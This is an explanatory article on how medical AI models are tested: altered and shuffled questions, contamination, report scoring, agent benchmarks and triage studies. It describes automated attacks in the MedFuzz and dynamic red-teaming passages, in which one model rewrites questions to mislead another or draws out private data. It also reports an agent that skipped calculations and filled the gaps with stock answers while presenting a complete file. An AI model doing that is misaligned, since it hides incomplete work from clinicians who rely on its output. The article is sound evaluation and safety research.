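Newer models did better on the altered questions as well as on ordinary tests. With images, GPT-5 answered 124 of the 175 shuffled questions correctly, compared with 82 for GPT-4o. It was also ten percentage points more accurate than GPT-4o on the questions with swapped images. Gu and colleagues accept that these gains in ability are real but call them modest.

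All six models date from 2025 or earlier, and their developers have since released much stronger ones. A model from late 2026 may not lose 32 points when someone swaps the picture, but higher scores alone would not show that the problem is gone, because a model can do well on the original questions and still lose points when they are altered. Only new tests can show how newer models do on both.

SAIL Lab publishes one such test for newer models on a leaderboard for medical AI. It asks a yes-or-no question about a chest X-ray in several wordings, such as "Is there a pleural effusion?" and "Does this X-ray show fluid around the lung?" (an invented pair), and counts how often the answer flips between two wordings. The questions come from the hardest in two X-ray collections, PadChest and VinDr, so the results do not represent everyday use. Claude Opus 5, a 2026 model from Anthropic, gave these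 results on 500 questions from each:

| | PadChest | VinDr |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of wordings compared | 2,368 | 1,934 |
| Pairs with different answers | 137 (5.8%) | 205 (10.6%) |
| Accuracy | 72.0% | 15.0% |
| Share of "yes" answers by the model | 14.8% | 15.0% |
| Share of "yes" answers in the key | 40.4% | 100% |

Consistency is useful only when the answers are also accurate. Claude kept its answer in about nine out of ten VinDr pairs but was wrong 85% of the time. Every finding in that set was present, and the model usually answered "no". A program that always answered "no" would never change its answer, but it would score zero on VinDr because it would miss every abnormality.

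Even a 5.8% flip rate matters in practice. Two doctors who ask about the same X-ray in slightly different words could get opposite answers, and neither would know. A hospital can reduce this particular risk by fixing the wording in its software, provided that it also tests that exact wording. (SAIL Lab puts the 95% interval for the PadChest rate at 4.9% to 6.8%. Those limits match a formula that treats all 2,368 pairs as independent, but many pairs share a question and an X-ray, so the true uncertainty is probably greater.)

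### Contamination and how researchers detect it

Altered questions can also help reveal contamination, which is the presence of test material in a model's training data. Contamination can happen without dishonesty, because developers train models on enormous collections of text and images from the internet, where many benchmark questions appear with their answers. Gu and colleagues note that models could accidentally memorise their own questions in this way.

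A simple calculation shows the effect on a score. Let a be the model's accuracy on unfamiliar questions and m the share of test questions whose answers it has memorised. Then:

observed accuracy = m + (1 − m) × a

If a model can answer 60% of unfamiliar questions and has memorised the answers to a quarter of the test, it will score 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.60 = 70%. It would lose the extra ten points with new patients, because it has not memorised their cases.

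The most direct check is to search the training data for the test questions. Exact copies are easy to find, but translations, paraphrases and discussions of a question are not. Outsiders can't run this search for most commercial models because the companies keep their training data private.

Researchers without access to the training data can test for memorisation by giving the model the first half of a question and checking whether it completes the rest word for word. If it does, it was almost certainly trained on the text, though it may have memorised the answer even if it can't complete the question.

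The shuffled-order test that Xu and colleagues ran on Slake and Path-VQA also works without the training data, provided that the model reveals the probabilities it assigns to text. Suppose researchers try n random orders, and k of them get a probability at least as high as the published order. The chance of a result this extreme without any memorisation is:

p = (1 + k) / (1 + n)

If the published order scores better than all 99 random orders, the p-value is 1%. This calculation is valid only if the published order is no more natural than the others. Path-VQA doesn't meet that condition because its questions are grouped by slide.

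New questions avoid the problem for a while. Buckley and colleagues, for example, used NEJM questions published after GPT-4V Turbo's training ended. Hospitals can also supply material that was never public. In *Automated Report-Derived Oncology VQA Benchmark for Evaluating Vision-Language Models*, Liu, Gu and colleagues (2026) name possible leakage into training data as a weakness of existing image tests, and instead generate questions about three-dimensional cancer scans from written reports. However, outsiders can't check a private test's questions for mistakes.

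### When the right answer is "none of the other answers"

Bedi and colleagues (2025) altered multiple-choice medical questions so that a memorised answer would be useless. They replaced the correct option with "none of the other answers", which became the new correct answer, and left the patient's story unchanged. In PsyPost's *Top AI models fail spectacularly when faced with slightly altered medical questions*, Bedi reports that some models' accuracy fell from 80% to 42%.

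This does not mean that the models had memorised 38% of the answers. In the example above, a model with 60% true accuracy scored 70% because it had memorised a quarter of the test. Suppose that when those questions are altered, it picks the option most like the answer it remembers and gets them all wrong. It then scores 0.75 × 0.60 = 45%, a fall of 25 points, although memorisation had added only ten.

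The new questions can also be harder for reasons unrelated to memory. In the invented case of the tall, thin young smoker with sudden chest pain, replacing "pneumothorax" with "none of the other answers" leaves pneumonia, pulmonary embolism and rib fracture as the other options. Without the X-ray, a pulmonary embolism (a clot in the lung's arteries) is a reasonable choice, since it also causes sudden pain and breathlessness. Ruling out all three diagnoses is harder than choosing the most likely of four. An error in the original answer key, like those that physicians found in MedQA, would also make the altered question's answer wrong.

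Models may also have learned that "none of the above" is seldom correct in exams, which would be a test-taking habit rather than memorisation of particular questions. Researchers could measure this habit by replacing a distractor with "none of the above" and keeping the correct answer in the list. If accuracy barely changed in that version but fell sharply when "none of the above" replaced the correct answer, the presence of an unfamiliar option could not explain the fall. Giving doctors the original questions and both altered versions would show how much harder the task becomes for people.

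A fall to 42% matters for use with patients, whatever the cause. Software that suggests diagnoses from a fixed list will eventually be used for a patient whose condition is not on the list. A model that picks the closest match in that case is dangerous even if it has memorised nothing.

### Letting another model alter the questions

A researcher can write only so many altered questions by hand. Microsoft's *MedFuzz*, an earlier project, automated the work by setting one language model to attack another:

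1. The target model answers a medical exam question using the best available methods, such as worked examples and several attempts.
2. If the answer is correct, the attacking model studies the target's reasoning and its confidence.
3. The attacker rewrites the question in a way that should leave the correct answer unchanged but might mislead the target.
4. The target answers the new version with no memory of earlier ones, while the attacker remembers every attempt.
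5. The cycle repeats until the target gets the question wrong or the attacker reaches a limit.

The attacker might add details about the patient that invite a false assumption but have no bearing on the diagnosis. Real notes are full of such details, so the weaknesses this exposes can be realistic. But the attacker is also a language model and may accidentally change the correct answer, so a response from the target that is marked wrong could be right. Doctors therefore need to check a sample of the successful attacks.

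Pan, Jian and colleagues took automated attacks further in a July 2026 *Nature Health* study of "dynamic red teaming", which means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses and adapting the attacks to its answers. The models' median accuracy on ordinary MedQA questions was above 80%. When the researchers attacked the questions that models had answered correctly, 94% of those answers failed.

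The team also attacked models on HealthBench, a set of realistic health questions with free-text answers. Leading models had failure rates above 70%, which suggests the weakness isn't limited to multiple-choice exams. In other tests, the researchers got models to leak private information in 86% of scenarios. Adding cues that invite biased thinking changed the models' clinical recommendations in 81% of fairness tests. MCML (2026), a machine-learning centre in Munich whose members led the study, calls top medical models "shockingly fragile" outside familiar conditions.

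The 94% is easy to misread as the share of patients for whom a model would fail. It measures what happens when an attacker keeps looking for a weak point, and the result depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. If each change misleads a model with probability q, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

With q at 10%, the chance is 65% after ten attempts and 94% after 27. A model that withstood nine out of ten single changes could therefore still fail on almost every question under a long enough attack. (These numbers are only an illustration. Real attempts are not independent, because an attacker learns from its failures.)

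A hospital needs to know how often a model fails on the variation found in its own patients' notes, and whether a determined search can find a dangerous failure. Testing the model on a random sample of those notes answers the first question. Red teaming is suited to the second, but it doesn't measure how often failures occur in ordinary use. The fairest way to compare two models is to give the attacker the same number of attempts against each.

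### Checking the explanations

Gu and colleagues also asked the models for step-by-step reasoning on around 100 questions from the NEJM Image Challenge and the radiology benchmark VQA-RAD. Accuracy fell for every model except o4-mini, which gained 2 to 5 points. On another benchmark, OmniMedVQA, setting o3 to reason for longer brought only small and inconsistent improvements.

The researchers then read the explanations. In some, a model reached the right answer using features that weren't in the image. In others, a model misread the image at the start, and each further step made the mistake sound more convincing. In a third group, a model described the image region by region, but the description had no clear connection to the final answer.

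The audit shows that these failures occur but not how common they are, because the preprint doesn't give the share of explanations affected. Some of the published examples also have a simpler cause, which is that the researchers required GPT-5 to reply with only an option before they asked for its reasons. An explanation written after the answer may justify it rather than record how the model reached it. The same could be true of the detailed findings that models in the *Mirage* study described in nonexistent images.

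A model's explanation can be medically correct but unfaithful, meaning it does not reflect what led the model to its answer. Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) tested three widely used commercial models for this problem in *Faithful or Just Plausible?* They worked only from inputs and outputs because they had no access to the models' internal calculations. They warn that patients and clinicians may trust explanations that are coherent but misleading.

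A researcher can run such tests by altering the question. For example, they could add a line to the pneumothorax case stating that a colleague suspects a pulmonary embolism. If the model switches to pulmonary embolism but justifies it entirely by the patient's pulse and oxygen level, its explanation has left out what changed its answer. The researcher could also insert an error into the model's written reasoning and have it continue from there. If the final answer stays the same, the model probably didn't depend on that step, although it may have detected the error and worked around it.

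Doctors who read a single explanation have no such comparison. They should check whether the X-ray shows the collapsed lung that the model describes, but even if it does, they can't tell whether the model used the X-ray or the colleague's note.

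## Tests of written reports and longer clinical tasks

The invented pneumothorax question supplies the patient's story, the right X-ray, and four possible diagnoses, one of which is correct. A doctor on duty starts without any of these and must decide which questions to ask and which tests to order, notice what matters in the results, name the disease without a list, and then act. Newer tests measure how well models do parts of that work. They are harder to score because the answers aren't single letters that can be checked against a key.

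### How radiologists rated Med-Gemini's reports

A radiologist's report usually has a findings section, which describes what the image shows, and an impression, which states what the findings probably mean. Med-Gemini-2D wrote both sections from a single frontal chest X-ray. For *Advancing Multimodal Medical Capabilities of Gemini*, Google had radiologists compare each generated report with the original from the hospital's files. The radiologists saw the two reports in random order and did not know which was which.

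The radiologists mainly judged whether each report would lead to the right care. They could rate the two reports as equivalent, prefer the one that captured more findings when both would lead to the right care, or decide that only one or neither would.

| | US hospital (MIMIC-CXR) | Indian hospital group (IND1) |
|---|---|---|
| X-rays rated | 306 | 300 |
| AI report as good or better, normal X-rays | 57% | 96% |
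| AI report as good or better, abnormal X-rays | 43% | 65% |
| AI report would lead to the right care, all X-rays | 72% | 88% |

Google excluded cases in which neither report would have led to the right care, so in the remaining 28% of US cases and 12% of Indian cases, only the original report was adequate. The model's serious errors included missed nodules, missed pneumothoraces and misjudged tube positions.

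Normal X-rays are easier to report because a few standard sentences cover most of them. The overall result therefore depends on how many normal X-rays the test contains. In the Indian set, the model's reports were as good or better in 75% of all cases, which implies that about a third of the X-rays were normal. In a clinic where 80% were normal, the same model would reach about 90% without being any better at describing disease:

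0.80 × 96% + 0.20 × 65% ≈ 90%

The original reports are also an imperfect standard. The radiologists who wrote them often had a side view or earlier X-rays, while the model received one frontal image. In one published example, the model's report described the chest as unusually deep from front to back. A reviewing radiologist classed this as a hallucination because doctors usually judge depth from a side view.

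Google discarded the ratings of two of the seven radiologists, who hardly agreed with the two chest specialists on the panel. (Their average kappa, a measure of agreement, was below 0.2, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.) Dropping unreliable raters is reasonable, but it shows how much the results depend on who rates.

### Reports on CT scans

Med-Gemini-3D did much worse on 92 CT scans of the head and neck. A single radiologist compared its reports with the originals:

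| | Normal scans (27) | Abnormal scans (65) | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI report as good or better | 15% | 18% | 17% |
| AI report would lead to the right care | 45% | 57% | 53% |

With only 92 scans, the 95% interval around the 53% extends about ten points either way. The model also received only one image series from each scan, although it did have the patient's history.

The result for normal scans is more worrying. About 15 of the model's 27 reports on them would have led to the wrong care. These scans had no abnormalities to miss, so the model had presumably described problems that did not exist. Across all the scans, roughly half of the serious errors were missed findings, and the other half were invented findings, such as cysts or subdural haematomas (bleeding between the brain and the skull). A healthy person with such a report might be admitted to hospital and given more scans.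 Google's researchers acknowledge that the CT results "do not yet reach performance required for clinical use".

### What automatic report scores miss

Radiologists' time is expensive, so developers usually score reports with software. Older measures such as BLEU and ROUGE count the words and phrases that a generated report shares with the original. RadGraph F1 compares the reports' medical content. Software extracts the body parts and observations from each report, notes whether each observation is present or absent and what it relates to, and calculates an F1 score from the matching items.

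Med-Gemini's RadGraph F1 on the US X-rays was 24.4%, compared with 20.5% for the best earlier model that wrote both sections. Radiologists judged that 72% of the model's reports on X-rays from the same collection would lead to the right care, so the F1 score does not mean that three-quarters of each report was wrong.

This is partly because two good reports can mention different things. In one example from the paper, the radiologist wrote that the lungs were clear. The model's report instead ruled out consolidation, fluid, a pneumothorax and oedema. A reviewing radiologist found the model's report reasonable, even though the two reports have few items in common.

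A high score can also hide a dangerous omission. Suppose the original report contains five findings: fluid around the lung, a slightly enlarged heart, calcium in the aorta, an old rib fracture and a small pneumothorax. In a simplified version of the score, each finding counts as one item. A report that leaves out only the calcium has a precision of 100% and a recall of 80%:

F1 = 2 × 1 × 0.8 / (1 + 0.8) ≈ 0.89

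A report that leaves out only the pneumothorax gets exactly the same score, although this omission could kill the patient.

Different scores can also rank the same models in opposite orders. On CIDEr, another measure of shared wording, an older model called CvT-21DistillGPT2 scored 36.1 and Med-Gemini scored 17.5. On RadGraph F1, the older model scored 15.4% and Med-Gemini scored 24.4%. Google did not calculate RadGraph F1 for the Indian X-rays because the software was trained on US reports and could not handle the Indian format. A hospital outside the US would have to check that such a score works on its own reports before relying on it.

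### The "basilar ganglia" error

One of the example CT reports that Google published contains the phrase "old left basilar ganglia infarct". An infarct is tissue that has died because its blood supply failed. The basal ganglia are structures deep in the brain, and the basilar artery runs along the brainstem, but there are no "basilar ganglia". The paper's caption describes the example as a correct report on an abnormal scan.

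The phrase "basilar ganglia" appeared in the paper and in Google's launch blog post in May 2024. Futurism's *Heads, Shoulders, Knees, and Basilar Ganglia* reports that the error went unnoticed for more than a year, until the neurologist Bryan Moore pointed it out. The Verge published the story on 4 August 2025, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1164*.

Google first changed "basilar" to "basal" in the blog post without announcing the correction, and its staff told Moore that "basilar" was a typo. After Moore publicly criticised the unannounced edit, Google restored the original word and added a caption. According to a news report archived by the AI Incident Database, Google said in the caption that "basilar" was a common transcription error that the model had learned from its training data, and that the meaning of the report was unchanged. Google did not change the paper.

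Google's explanation is plausible, because many radiologists dictate their reports and a model trained on hundreds of thousands of reports will learn the mistakes in them too. A doctor would probably understand what the phrase meant. But correcting the word doesn't show that the patient had an infarct there. The radiologist mentioned none in the original report, and the model wrote in its next sentence that no infarction is visible. The model may have found an infarct that the radiologist missed, or it may have reported one that wasn't there. Someone would have to re-examine the scan to find out which.

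A single example shows that the model could produce a term for anatomy that doesn't exist and that the people who prepared the paper could miss the error, but it doesn't show how often such errors occur. The ratings of the 92 CT reports are much better evidence of that, and they reflect worse on the model than one wrong word does. Michael Pencina, who directs Duke AI Health, told The Verge that the consequences of such an error are what matter. By that standard, reporting a haemorrhage that isn't there is worse than misnaming a structure, even if the report uses correct medical terms.

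### MedHELM

Benchmark developers have also tried to cover more of the work doctors do with text. *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (2026), published in *Nature Medicine*, began with a list of 121 tasks that 29 clinicians helped to refine. The list includes planning treatment, writing up a visit, answering patients' messages and assigning billing codes. The researchers assembled 37 benchmarks to represent these tasks and ran nine language models on them. They keep 14 of the datasets private, partly so that developers can't train on them.

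Where a task has a fixed answer, software checks for a match. For 13 benchmarks with free-text answers, three language models act as a jury and rate each answer for accuracy, completeness and clarity. These are the ranges of the nine models' average scores, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Type of work | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|
| Patient communication and education | 0.76–0.89 |
| Clinical notes | 0.74–0.85 |
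| Clinical decisions | 0.63–0.77 |
| Medical research | 0.65–0.75 |
| Administration | 0.53–0.63 |

The models were best at writing and worse at calculating medical values, querying databases and choosing billing codes. This pattern would be hard to guess from MedQA, where the strongest models score above 90%.

DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini did best overall, each winning 66% of its head-to-head comparisons with the other models. This "win rate" does not measure how many answers were right. Even if all nine models gave dangerous advice, one of them would still have the highest win rate. The models date from early 2025 or before, so the scores are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026.

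The jury is the weakest part of the method. To check it, 20 clinicians rated 56 of the answers. The jury's agreement with them was 0.47, where 1 is perfect agreement, slightly higher than the clinicians' agreement with one another (0.43). The researchers take this as support for the jury. But BERTScore, an automatic measure of similarity to a reference answer, reached 0.44, and 56 answers are too few to show that the jury is better than BERTScore. Because the clinicians agreed so little with one another, they may not notice a difference between two models whose jury scores are close.

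### HealthBench

OpenAI's HealthBench consists of 5,000 health conversations with patients or health workers. The model being tested writes the next reply in each one. Doctors wrote criteria for each conversation, and another language model checks which of them the reply meets. If a user describes crushing chest pain, for example, the reply might gain points for telling them to call an ambulance and lose points for suggesting an antacid.

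A checklist of this kind gives credit for things that multiple-choice tests don't measure, such as warning of an emergency or asking for missing information. Longer replies can also score higher because they have more chances to meet a criterion. The MedHELM researchers argue that HealthBench favours exhaustive, cautious replies and is better suited to testing a chatbot working alone than one assisting a doctor. The model replies only once, so the test doesn't show how it would use the answer to a question it asked.

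### General models and specialised clinical tools

OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI are commercial tools that answer doctors' questions using medical literature. In 2026 *Nature Medicine* published a comparison of both with three general frontier models, by researchers at NYU Langone Health and the University of Texas at Austin. The first two columns below come from TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*, and the third from the study's *Peer Review File*:

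| System | MedQA (500 questions) | HealthBench (500 conversations) | Real queries (100), rated 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4% | 79.3 | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2% | 88.0 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2% | 77.0 | 3.52 |
| Google AI Overview | Not tested | Not tested | 3.27 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6% | 62.6 | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4% | 61.3 | 3.17 |

On MedQA, Claude's lead over OpenEvidence was three questions out of 500, which could easily be chance. The HealthBench gaps are much larger, but the journal's reviewers objected to the HealthBench part of the first draft because OpenAI had created the benchmark, an OpenAI model was the only judge, and another OpenAI model was being tested. The researchers then replaced the single judge with a panel of the three general models being tested. This reduced the influence of any one company, but the models were still judging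 a test in which they were competing.

In response to the criticism, the researchers also added the 100 real queries, which clinicians at NYU Langone had typed into the hospital's secure version of GPT during routine work. According to JMIR, three physicians from a group of 12 rated each answer for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity, without knowing which system had written it. All 12 ranked the general models above the clinical tools.

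These ratings are the most convincing part of the study, because the questions were new and the judges were human. However, one reviewer noted that the study did not compare the quality of the citations, and a doctor may prefer a slightly less complete answer if its claims can be checked against their sources. The physicians found no significant difference in harmful or invented content, but 100 queries are too few to detect rare dangers. An error that occurs in one out of 200 answers would not appear in about 60% of such tests.

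Another study of real queries had a different winner. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), which used questions that arose during patient care, OpenEvidence came first. The results give each other system a "worth" relative to OpenEvidence's value of 1. A worth of 0.40, for example, would mean that raters preferred OpenEvidence in about 71% of the comparisons that did not end in a tie:

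1 / (1 + 0.40) ≈ 0.71

Doctors probably learn to ask each tool the kind of question it answers well. If so, the queries from NYU Langone's GPT would have favoured the general models. This is only one possible explanation for the different results, because the two studies also scored the answers differently. A hospital choosing between such tools would learn more by collecting questions from its own doctors before they had used either.

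### Agents that work on scans and records

An agent is a model that works in steps, using software tools and deciding what to do next based on the results. In *HealthAgentBench*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested six agents on 75 medical tasks. The Microsoft Research team released the benchmark in June 2026 and has since added newer models. Each agent gets real patient data, short instructions and a computer with image-processing and statistics programs. It must decide for itself which slices of a CT scan to view or which tables to search.

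| Task | Number | Condition for a pass | Passes by the best agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct a chest X-ray report | 10 | No clinically significant error left | 6 |
| Identify abnormalities in a chest CT | 10 | Every answer right | 3 |
| Find torn ligaments and cartilage in knee MRIs | 10 | All six answers right | 2 |
| Mark the tumour on a tissue slide | 10 | F1 of at least 0.90 | 9 |
| Pick out the slides that contain tumour | 10 | Exactly the right slides | 6 |
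| Find planted errors in hospital data | 8 | All errors found, without too many false alarms | 4 |
| Calculate answers from patient records | 6 | Every answer right | 6 |
| Predict new diagnoses | 6 | At least as good as a standard statistical model | 6 |
| Predict cancer survival | 5 | Better than two standard models | 5 |

The best agent differed from task to task. Claude Opus 5.5 did best overall, with 43 passes out of 75 (57.3%), followed by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 with 38 each. The 95% interval for Opus 5.5 runs from about 46% to 68%, so its five-pass lead could be chance. Its 19-pass lead over the older Claude Opus 5, which had 24, is much less likely to be chance.

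The low scores on CT and MRI partly reflect the all-or-nothing scoring. Each MRI task contains scans of three patients and two questions about each. If an agent answers each question correctly with probability p, and its errors are independent, it passes with probability p⁶. An agent that was right 76% of the time would pass only about 20% of the tasks:

0.76⁶ ≈ 0.19

An agent could therefore pass two times out of ten while getting about three-quarters of the individual answers right. That is poor for questions with two possible answers, but far better than "20%" suggests. The CT answer key is also a weakness, because Liu and colleagues took it from the original radiology reports and no independent expert settled the cases in which an agent and the key disagreed.

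Some of the tasks are also easier than the work they represent. The researchers made the X-ray reports by taking correct ones and changing details such as the side of the body, the severity of a finding or whether it was present. The agent must correct these errors without adding new findings. A junior doctor's real draft might omit a nodule, and the agent's score wouldn't show whether it would notice. In the diagnosis prediction task, an agent passes if it matches a standard statistical model, which may itself be too inaccurate to guide treatment.

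When Claude Opus 5 had to answer 51 questions about patient records in one long task, it skipped 24 calculations and filled the gaps with the most common answers from its training examples. It got 27 questions right, compared with 48 when the same questions were split into five smaller tasks. A hospital would find this failure particularly hard to notice, because the finished file had an answer for every question. Opus 5.5 answered all 51 correctly both ways, so newer agents may have overcome this problem.

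Agents were also unreliable on long tasks in *CHI-Bench* (2026), which covers administrative work such as getting an insurer's approval for treatment. The best agent, using Claude Opus 4.6, completed 28.0% of the tasks. No agent reached 20% when a task counted only if all three attempts succeeded, and success fell to 3.8% when agents had to do all the tasks in one session. These results date from May 2026, before recent models made large gains on HealthAgentBench, so current agents may do better.

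A pass also shows only that the final result was right. An agent could order the correct drug after opening another patient's record by mistake, or without checking that the order had gone through. *How to benchmark medical AI agents* (Ruhrberg Estévez and Kather, 2026) calls for tests that also assess the reasoning, the safety of each step and the use of resources. *MedHarnessBench* (Tang and Wang, 2026) applies a similar idea to 342 tasks, scoring seven aspects of the process separately from the outcome, including whether the agent verified its actions and stayed within its authority.

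### Microsoft's stepwise diagnosis system

Microsoft's MAI-DxO takes on a different part of a doctor's work, deciding what to find out next. A program called an orchestrator has a language model play a panel of clinical experts. The panel chooses which questions to ask the patient and which tests to order until it settles on a diagnosis. Lapid (2026), in *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (Reuters, 22 October), describes a study in *Science* in which the system was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases. It also chose tests with a lower estimated cost, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026).

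More dramatic figures circulated before the *Science* paper. Space Daily's *Microsoft’s experimental AI diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, correctly solved up to 85.5%* (2026) describes a test on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, in which the system's best configuration solved 85.5% and 21 experienced physicians averaged 20%. This would make the system more than four times as accurate as the physicians, so the comparison in *Science* probably used a different set-up or different cases.

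The physicians' 20% is a poor guide to how doctors perform at work. They were generalists, the cases came from many specialties, and the journal had chosen them because they were hard. Clinicians without a search engine did about as badly on similar cases in Saab and colleagues' test of Med-Gemini. The comparison was also a simulation, whereas a family doctor with a puzzling patient would normally look things up, ask a colleague or refer the patient to a specialist. A comparison can represent ordinary care only if the physicians have the same help.

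The simulation also limits what the evaluation can show about how well the system chooses medical tests. A published case contains results only for the tests that the patient's doctors ordered. If the system asks for a different one, the simulation has to make up a result or refuse to give one. And because every patient has a disease considered worth publishing, the evaluation can't show how often the system would order needless scans for someone with an ordinary headache.

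### Images and what remains artificial

Few of these tests require a model to interpret an image. The exceptions are Med-Gemini's report comparisons and five of the nine kinds of task in HealthAgentBench. MedHarnessBench also includes some tools that handle images. MedHELM, HealthBench, the comparison of clinical tools and Microsoft's diagnosis test use text, sometimes with data from patient records. In the text-only tests, a person has already looked at any scan and described the findings in words, so a system could do well on all of them and still be unable to read an X-ray. The same gap separates Med-Gemini's MedQA score from its scores on questions with images.

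Even the tests with images use past cases. Someone had already decided that the patient needed a scan, and the scan was good enough to keep. The agent in HealthAgentBench can choose which slices to view, but it can't get a clearer image or examine the patient's knee. The correct answer usually comes from the same hospital record, so a model that correctly reports something the original doctor missed may lose points.

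According to the supplement to the *Nature Medicine* comment *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), most studies comparing physicians with AI use simulated or neatly structured cases, and good results in them do not establish safety or effectiveness in real care.

Nobody acts on the answers in these tests. If a generated report describes a haemorrhage that isn't there, a radiologist marks it as an error. In a hospital, a tired doctor might accept the report, or spend longer checking it than writing a new one would have taken. Only studies of doctors using these reports at work can show how often each happens.

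## What an average accuracy hides about errors and patients

Two models with the same accuracy can cause very different amounts of harm. One may make its mistakes on minor complaints and the other on emergencies, or one may fail mainly on young patients or on X-rays from another hospital. The harm also depends on how common the disease is and whether the model gives any sign that it may be wrong.

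### False alarms when a disease is rare

Imagine a screening test with a sensitivity and a specificity of 91.1% each, so it flags 91.1% of the people who have a disease and clears 91.1% of those who don't. A clinic uses it on 10,000 people, 1% of whom have the disease:

| | Have the disease | Don't have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 91 | 881 | 972 |
| No alarm | 9 | 9,019 | 9,028 |

Only 91 of the 972 alarms are right, or about 9%. This share is the positive predictive value (PPV). It depends on the prevalence, which is how common the disease is among the people tested:

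PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

| Prevalence | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% |
| 1% | 9% |
| 10% | 53% |
| 50% | 91% |

The test's accuracy is 91.1% in every row. Even at 1% prevalence the test is somewhat useful, because a positive result raises a person's chance of having the disease from 1% to 9%, and a negative result lowers it to 0.1%. But a clinic that treated everyone who tested positive would treat almost ten healthy people for each sick one.

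Med-Gemini's 91.1% on MedQA is the share of exam questions it answered correctly. That score is neither a sensitivity nor a specificity, and it can't be converted into the share of the model's alarms in a clinic that would be correct.

False alarms are also common in tests on real X-rays. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two classifiers on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). A classifier scores each finding on a fixed list and writes no text. The AUROC, a common measure of these scores, is the chance that an X-ray with a finding scores higher than one without it. The two classifiers had good AUROCs of about 0.85 and 0.84 at the NIH, but 47% to 66% of their flags were false alarms, depending on the classifier and the hospital.

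For one classifier, 64% of flags were wrong at the NIH and 47% at Stanford. Disease was more common in the Stanford set, which would make more of the flags correct: 31% of its X-rays showed an enlarged heart, compared with 2.5% at the NIH. The Stanford answer key was also better, because radiologists had agreed on it, while software had extracted the NIH key from written reports. Some of the NIH flags counted as wrong may therefore have been right.

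### Missed emergencies and needless referrals

Suppose 1,000 patients contact a triage service, which decides how urgently each one needs care, and 100 of them have an emergency. Two imagined systems make 50 mistakes each:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Emergencies missed | 45 | 5 |
| Needless trips to the emergency department | 5 | 45 |
| Accuracy | 95% | 95% |

If missing an emergency does 20 times as much harm as a needless trip, System A's mistakes add up to 905 units of harm (45 × 20 + 5) and System B's to 145 (5 × 20 + 45). The factor of 20 is a judgement, and a service with an overcrowded emergency department might choose a lower one, but System B does less harm as long as a missed emergency is worse than a needless trip.

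The same reasoning shows when to send a patient in. Let p be the chance of an emergency and k the harm of a missed emergency relative to a needless trip. Keeping the patient at home has an expected harm of p × k, and sending the patient in has an expected harm of 1 − p. Sending the patient in is therefore better when:

p > 1 / (1 + k)

If missing a heart attack is 20 times as harmful as sending someone to hospital unnecessarily, a patient should go to hospital once their chance of a heart attack exceeds about 5%. Accuracy counts both mistakes equally, which raises that threshold to 50%, so a system built purely to maximise accuracy would keep a patient with a 40% chance of a heart attack at home.

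In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) counted the two kinds of mistake separately for five language models and a group of physicians. GPT-4o was right in 91.7% of the triage decisions and the physicians in 90.5%, but most of the models recommended unnecessary care more often than the physicians did. The physicians' score may be too high because the answer key was the majority vote of three physicians. If the researchers scored the same three, each physician was marked against an answer they had helped to set. The study also used models that are old by the standards of late 2026 and cases without images.

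### The ChatGPT Health triage test

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. That month, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested it with 60 written vignettes in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. They presented each vignette in 16 versions, for a total of 960 responses, varying the patient's race, gender and access to care and whether family or friends had played down the symptoms. Three physicians had set the correct urgency for each case, using guidelines from medical societies.

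Half the responses concerned cases with a single correct answer:

| Correct advice | Responses | Right | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 128 | 35.2% | – | 64.8% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | – |
| All | 480 | 66.2% | 9.0% | 24.8% |

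The overall accuracy of 66.2% hides the most serious result. ChatGPT Health gave advice that was not urgent enough in 52% of its responses about emergencies. That figure became the study's headline, but it comes from 33 of 64 responses about only two conditions. The chatbot under-triaged worsening asthma in 28 of 32 responses and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood, in 5 of 32. The study's supplement also reports 128 responses about stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a torn aorta, all of which sent the patient to the emergency department. Including these responses lowers the under-triage rate to 17% (33 of 192). Neither rate is a reliable estimate for emergencies in general, because both depend heavily on which conditions the researchers chose.

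Extra information sometimes made the responses worse. All five errors on ketoacidosis occurred when the message included lab results and vital signs. In one scenario about suicidal thoughts, a crisis support notice appeared in all 16 responses to messages without such data and in none of the 16 responses to messages with it. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) adds that the chatbot identified early signs of respiratory failure in one asthma case but still advised waiting.

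OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold". According to Medical Economics, the company said that the tool is meant for conversations with follow-up questions, that only a limited number of users had access, and that it was still working on safety before a wider release. The researchers did instruct the chatbot to answer with a single letter from A to D, even if it would normally have asked for more information.

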